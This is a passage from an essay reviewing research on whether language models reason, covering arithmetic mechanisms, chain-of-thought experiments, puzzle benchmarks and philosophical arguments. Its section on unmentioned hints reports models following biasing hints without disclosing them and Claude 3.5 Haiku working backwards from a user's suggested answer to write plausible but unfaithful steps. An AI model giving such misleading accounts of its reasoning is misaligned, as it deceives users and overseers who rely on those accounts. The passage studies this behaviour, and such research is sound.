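| Between 140 and 165 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Nikankin and colleagues tested this account by switching neurons off. When they switched off all the neurons for one type of rule, accuracy on the problems it applied to fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95%, and accuracy on other problems fell less. The models still got many of the affected problems right, partly because other rules still raised the correct answer's score. In one model, switching off 25 neurons per layer from the rules that applied to a problem reduced accuracy almost to zero. When the 8-billion-parameter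 Llama got problems wrong, plenty of rules applied to them, but those rules raised the correct answer's score slightly less than on problems it got right. The researchers conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or a memory of particular sums.

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) gives a more unified account, even though one of its models, GPT-J, is also in Nikankin's study. It reports that models represent numbers along a helix, which rises with the size of the number and turns in cycles. One cycle repeats every ten numbers and so records the last digit, while another repeats every two and records whether the number is even. The models then add by what the paper calls the Clock algorithm. On a dial with ten positions 36 degrees apart, 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324. These add up to 540 degrees, or one full turn and 180 degrees,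 which is the position of 5, the last digit of 15. In some layers, a helix for the sum with nine parameters fitted the network's activity better than a general statistical summary with 27 dimensions.

Nikankin and colleagues think cyclical features like these are only part of the mechanism. The two accounts may also describe the same activity at different levels of detail, because a neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 is responding to one position on the dial.

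The models may calculate by a different rule or by no rule at all, depending on what their small rules do together. Someone can work out a sum from its last digit and an estimate that is off by less than 5. Neurons that supply the digit and the estimate carry out a correct method, even if they contribute in no particular order and none of them represents the method. Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to add two-digit numbers this way. But a rule about results between 150 and 180 is useless for sums in the millions. Longer sums are a better test of whether a model has a general procedure, such as carrying, which works for numbers of any length. Nikankin and colleagues studied models that read a number such as 226 as a single token, but they note that models that read one digit at a time might work differently.

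### Carrying in longer sums

The sum of 4,866 and 5,133 is 9,999, but the sum of 4,867 and 5,133 is 10,000. Changing the last digit of one number changes every digit of the answer. A person who adds from right to left has no trouble with this. A language model that writes the answer from left to right has to account for any carry from the columns to the right before it writes the first digit.

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied how Qwen3-4B, a small language model, does this when it adds three ten-digit numbers. They define a carry potential, Φ, from the column sums to the right of the current digit:

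Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1,000 + …

where r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column, r₂ the sum in the one after it, and so on. The true carry is Φ rounded down to a whole number. For the thousands digit of 4,866 + 5,133, the column sums to the right are 9, 9 and 9, so Φ is 0.999 and there is no carry. With 4,867 they are 9, 9 and 10, so Φ is 1 and the carry is 1.

Wen and colleagues found that the network's activity changes smoothly with Φ. They propose that the model estimates Φ with some random error and then rounds it down. If the error has a standard deviation of 0.1, the model almost never gets the carry wrong when Φ is 0.5, but it carries a one by mistake 31% of the time when Φ is 0.95. As this predicts, most of the model's actual mistakes occurred when Φ was near a whole number. The researchers also read the column sum and the carry potential from the network's activity and used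 them to detect and correct many of the model's wrong digits, which shows that the activity contained the information for the right answer even when the model wrote the wrong digit.

If this account is right, the model has a rule, though not the one taught in schools. It estimates the carry potential, which determines the carry, and it fails where a small error in the estimate matters most. But most of the evidence comes from reading the network's activity, which doesn't establish that the model normally uses the carry potential this way.

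*Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) reports that a small transformer learned to represent carries explicitly when its training on multiplication required it and the format was suitable. The paper suggests that large language models lack a systematic way of carrying because their training data never required them to learn one.

Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, tried to change carries inside Olmo-3-7B, an open model whose developers released versions from successive stages of training. In the first stage the model imitates worked answers, in the second it learns from a judge's preferences, and in the third it is rewarded for answers that a program can check. Probes could detect the carries about equally well at the first and last stages. Dalton then tested interventions on pairs of problems in which changing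 a carry should alter only one digit of the answer. The most successful intervention produced exactly that result in 8 of 64 pairs at the last stage and in 1 of 64 at the first. Another, which replaced the network's activity just before it wrote the relevant column, never produced that result.

These failures don't prove that the model doesn't use its internal record of the carry. It may spread the information over more places than Dalton altered, or represent it in a form that the interventions couldn't capture. But according to Dalton, nobody has yet found a mechanism in a large language model that changes one digit correctly, passes on the right carry and leaves the rest of the sum intact.

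### How written steps can help

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a limited number of operations in sequence before it produces a token. It can carry out more by writing out its steps, because each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next one. To add 4,867 and 5,133, a model can write that 7 and 3 make 10, so the last digit is 0 and the carry is 1. For the next column it needs only 6, 3 and the 1 it has just written. Each line requires a small sum, and the text stores the result. Researchers call this text a chain of thought.

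Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, describe the model's text as a scaffold for further reasoning. They cite a proof by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal that transformers which write intermediate steps can solve a strictly larger class of problems than those that must answer at once. The proof establishes what such networks could do, but a particular model might write steps and not use them. The text also can't contain the whole process, because the network still has to get from one line to the next without writing down how, as we would expect from Carroll's regress.

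Extra tokens can also help for reasons unrelated to their meaning. In 2024 Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman trained small transformers to write a row of dots before answering. The networks could then solve problems that they couldn't solve when they answered immediately. Each dot carries no information, but it gives the network another position at which to calculate. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (Højer, 2025) cites another study in which chains of thought improved performance on some tasks even when their content was invalid.

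If a model answers more accurately after writing out its steps, it may be using the content of those steps, or it may only be benefiting from the extra calculation done while writing them. Researchers can distinguish these possibilities by changing the steps while keeping the question the same.

### Removing and swapping steps

In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic cut a model's chains of thought short or inserted mistakes into them, then checked whether its answers changed. On some tasks the answer depended heavily on the written steps, while on others the model nearly always gave the same answer regardless. On those other tasks, it had apparently settled on an answer without needing the steps, so they resembled a justification more than a calculation.

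Dalton ran a newer version of this test on the same Olmo-3 models, with sums of two, four and six digits. On problems where the last model version finished its answer both with and without written steps, writing out the steps raised its accuracy by 6.2 percentage points. The earlier model versions had no statistically significant gain, but the difference in gain between the first and last versions was not significant either.

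Dalton then gave each version steps that another version had written and asked it for the final answer. All three did better with steps from the last version, and they did about equally well when given the same steps. The last stage of training had therefore improved the steps the model wrote more than its ability to use them. The content of the steps also mattered, because a model that ignored them would have done equally well with any version's steps.

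To find out which parts mattered, Dalton blocked the model's attention to one part of its written steps at a time and measured how much its later predictions changed. Blocking a restatement of the problem had little effect in any version. Blocking lines that applied a carry had more effect in the second and third versions than in the first. The second version was about as sensitive to these lines as the third, but its accuracy didn't improve as much, so a model can depend on its steps without benefiting much from them.

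These results suggest that Olmo-3 uses its written carries in its calculations, whereas Dalton could not establish this for the carries inside the network. The results apply only to answers that the model finished, and the last version often failed to finish six-digit sums because its output stopped making progress.

### Hints that go unmentioned

Researchers also test whether the written steps leave out a cause of the answer. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude a set of example questions in which the correct option was always A. The models then tended to choose A on new questions, and the reasons they wrote almost never mentioned the pattern. This kind of bias lowered their accuracy by as much as 36%.

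In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran similar tests on models trained to write long chains of thought. They added hints to the questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain option. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Later that year METR, which evaluates AI models, repeated the experiment with hints that were harder to use. When a model had to work something out to benefit from the hint, it nearly always wrote that work down.

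The two results are compatible. A model can adopt a professor's answer without writing any intermediate steps or mentioning the professor, but if the hint is a calculation, it needs the written steps to work out the answer. Unmentioned hints are therefore good evidence that a chain of thought can be incomplete, but weak evidence that its steps don't affect the answer.

Lindsey and colleagues looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it worked on a math problem. It had to multiply the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate unaided, by 5, and a person had suggested that the answer was 4. The model divided 4 by 5 internally and gave 0.8 as the cosine, so that its written steps led to the suggested answer. It became less likely to write 0.8 when the researchers suppressed the components involved in this division, and its steps changed to match when they changed the suggestion.

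In another problem the model needed the square root of 0.64. It calculated this from the square root of 64 and got the same result whatever answer the person suggested. A reader who saw only the text would find a plausible value of 0.8 in both cases, and could not tell that the model had calculated one and worked backwards to the other. People also produce reasons to suit a conclusion they already have, as Wason and Evans suspected the participants in their card experiments did.

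### Rewording the problem

If a model follows a general procedure, small changes to a problem that leave its logic intact shouldn't affect the answer. In *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, Song, Han and Goodman (2026) review many studies in which models gave different answers when researchers rephrased a question, reordered the information or added something irrelevant. They trace these failures partly to human biases in the training data and partly to the design of transformers, which can favour some positions in a text over others regardless of the data. Much of this work concerns models that developers have since replaced.

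In a well-known 2024 test, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Such details lowered accuracy by up to 65%, and by 17.5% for o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to write long chains of thought.

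The mistake suggests that the models had learned from school problems to use every number, since nearly every number in those problems matters. The models added correctly and then subtracted something they shouldn't have, so the mistake doesn't show that they had no procedure for adding. Deciding which facts are relevant is a separate task from calculating with them. Politzer and Braine's defence of mental logic similarly separates deciding which premises to believe from drawing the conclusion.

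Even the right answer can depend on which norm the researcher chooses. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, with 313 people in four languages. In one type of problem, Mary says that Paul will get €50 if he mows the lawn. The lawn has not been mowed, and the question is whether Paul got €50. Logically, the question is open, because Mary didn't say what happens if he doesn't mow. People tend to answer no, since they take Mary to mean that he gets the money *only* if he mows.

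In the other type, John isn't hungry, and Mary says that if he is hungry, there is pizza in the oven. Again, it doesn't follow logically that there is or isn't any pizza. People tend to answer that there is, because nobody thinks the pizza depends on John's appetite.

Morosi and colleagues report that people added such inferences in all four languages, while the models varied. Some models followed the logical meaning of "if" perfectly and ignored what a speaker would normally imply. Others applied a single interpretation to every sentence. Models designed for reasoning did no better than the rest. The models did fail to reason like people, as the researchers conclude, but by the standard Wason applied to his cards, a model that calls both questions open is right and most people are wrong. A "no" in the lawn problem is also ambiguous, because the experiment asked whether it was true "based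 on what Mary says" that Paul got the money, and someone could answer no to mean only that her statement doesn't establish it.

### Longer puzzles

Researchers can also keep the rules of a puzzle the same and make it longer. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a spare and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, she has to move the top n − 1 to the spare peg, move the largest disk, and then move the n − 1 back on top of it. If M(n) is the smallest number of moves, then

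M(n) = 2 × M(n − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1

Three disks take 7 moves and ten take 1,023, but the same short procedure solves both.

In 2025, Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple gave this puzzle and three others to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. The models solved small versions, but their accuracy fell to zero as the puzzles grew. They also wrote shorter chains of thought as the puzzles neared the size at which they failed, although they had room to write more. Giving them the procedure in the prompt hardly helped. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

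Alex Lawsen soon published a reply that listed a Claude model as co-author. He argued that the longest solutions would not have fitted within the models' output limits, and that some of Apple's river-crossing puzzles had no solution. When he instead asked models for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, they wrote a correct one.

Token limits can explain only some of the failures. If a move takes ten tokens, a limit of 64,000 tokens allows 6,400 moves, which is enough for 12 disks (4,095 moves) but not for 13 (8,191). The models also failed on puzzles with fewer than 12 disks. The program is weak evidence of reasoning too, since the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming textbooks.

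A small rate of slips may explain more. If a model makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time, and one mistake ruins the solution, its chance of success is 0.999 raised to the number of moves. That is 88% for 7 disks, 36% for 10 and under 2% for 12. Accuracy can therefore collapse even if the model uses the right procedure throughout, and a person writing out the 4,095 moves for 12 disks would probably fail too. But slips don't explain why the models wrote less on harder puzzles, which is the stronger part of Apple's evidence.

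Developers have since replaced all the models in this dispute, so the sizes at which they failed are a poor guide to current systems. But newer models still have trouble with long procedures that depend on every step. Dalton cites 2026 work by Bie and colleagues, who found that carries are difficult even for frontier models trained to reason. Olmo-3's unfinished six-digit sums are a modest example of the same problem. A system that can run a program avoids this difficulty by handing the repetitive part to a computer. The combined system then follows the rule even if the language model alone does not.

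### Is it reasoning?

Kempt and Lavie argue that imitating human reasoning can be a way of reasoning. They define reasoning as the ability to solve problems or produce new information by one's own intellectual capacity, and hold that it can be "purely behavioral". A model that imitates someone thinking a problem through can test an idea and correct mistakes in its own text. They accept that such reasoning is brittle and lacks common sense, but point out that people also use methods they don't fully understand, and that children learn to reason partly by copying others.

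They also consider a stronger view, that the written steps describe a symbolic calculation already going on inside the network. They think this is implausible for many cases, and Claude's story about carrying the one supports their doubt. Their own view doesn't require the text to be an accurate report, because the model is supposed to reason through the imitation itself.

Block's machine is an obvious difficulty for a purely behavioural definition of reasoning, since it could also produce a sensible chain of thought for every problem. Kempt and Lavie could reply that the machine has no intellectual capacity of its own, but then whether something reasons depends on more than its behaviour. They also credit language models with reasoning because the models build on what they have written. If models did just as well after someone scrambled their steps, Kempt and Lavie should therefore count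 that as evidence against the models' reasoning. The experiments with dots come close to showing this for a few specially trained networks. Dalton's swapped steps support Kempt and Lavie, because better text led to better answers.

Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, take the opposite position. They focus on abduction, or reasoning from evidence to the hypothesis that would explain it. A model resembles a mechanic when it suggests that a car won't start on a cold morning because the battery is weak. On their account, though, the model only produces a likely continuation of the text, and its answers look like abduction because its training data are full of people's explanations. They hold the same view of hidden steps. They say that GPT-5.1 writes a private draft before it answers, but produces it like any other text, one predicted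 token at a time.

They are right that convincing explanations are poor evidence of how a model produced them. But they conclude too quickly from the randomness that the model isn't reasoning. The random choice of a token comes after the network has computed the probabilities, so it doesn't show how the network computed them. Always taking the most probable token would remove the randomness, but it wouldn't make a system that only parrots text able to reason. In Sanborn and Chater's theory, the brain also samples at random, and this sampling is how people carry out Bayesian inference.

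It is also hard to tell what evidence Floridi and colleagues would accept. If a model fails when someone alters a puzzle, they take it as a sign that the model had learned a template. If it outperforms people, they suggest that it may have seen many similar examples. If developers added a component for abduction, they say, this would only confirm that current models lack one. Each reply is reasonable, but together they leave little that could count against Floridi and colleagues' view. They expect models to fail on truly new problems, so consistent success on such problems should count against it. They also claim that models only use learned patterns of words, so evidence that a model manipulates information about the world inside its network should count too. Balcells and colleagues' interventions on belief states are an early example of experiments that look for such evidence.

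Højer objects to using the word "reasoning" for language models because dictionaries and researchers define it as thinking in a logical and systematic way. He describes a language model as a Markov process, in which the probabilities of the next token depend only on the current text, up to a maximum length. Nothing in this description or in the training objective requires the model to follow logic. At best, it learns to treat logically equivalent texts alike because they were treated alike in its training data.

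He proposes two measures of how far it succeeds. The first compares the model's probabilities before and after a rewording that preserves the logic. If the model gives "yes" 90% and "no" 10% for one wording, but "yes" 70% and "no" 30% for an equivalent one, the two distributions differ by 0.2. The second is the probability the model gives to a conclusion that follows by a rule such as modus ponens. If that probability is 95%, the model's inference falls short by 0.05.

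These measures would make it easier to compare studies, but the Markov description doesn't support Højer's conclusion as well as he thinks. A computer with limited memory that runs Rips's program for proving theorems also moves from one state to the next according to fixed probabilities, all of them 0 or 1. The description therefore fits systems whether or not they follow logical rules. A perfect score wouldn't settle the matter for Højer either, because he says the measures would show only how stable the model is, and people wouldn't score perfectly, since their choices change with the wording of a problem. He denies that models implement explicit logical mechanisms, so the evidence against him would have to come from inside a network. A strong counterexample would be a mechanism that applied modus ponens to unfamiliar sentences, and whose removal disrupted those inferences and little else.

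On the remaining view, whether a system reasons depends on the process it uses. In 2023 Philip Johnson-Laird, whose theory of mental models competes with mental logic, and Marco Ragni proposed replacing the Turing test with a three-part investigation: give a program psychological tests of reasoning, ask it how it understands its own reasoning, and examine its source code. Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition shows that the parts can give conflicting results. The model gets the sum right but describes a procedure it didn't use. It has no source code that would reveal the actual procedure, which lies in weights learned in training rather than written by programmers. For the third part, researchers have to intervene on the network instead.

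Anyone who holds this view must say which processes count before looking at the results. If only the methods people use count, Block's Martians could not reason, however well their minds worked. A more workable requirement is the weakened form of Boghossian's condition, that a reasoner would give up a conclusion on losing confidence in the premises. Researchers can test this by changing a written step and checking whether the answer changes. A defender of the process view would then have to judge whether a model reasons by whether its answer reliably depends on its grounds, regardless of how good the answer is or how strange the mechanism. By that test, the model that Lanham and colleagues studied reasoned in writing on some tasks and not on others.
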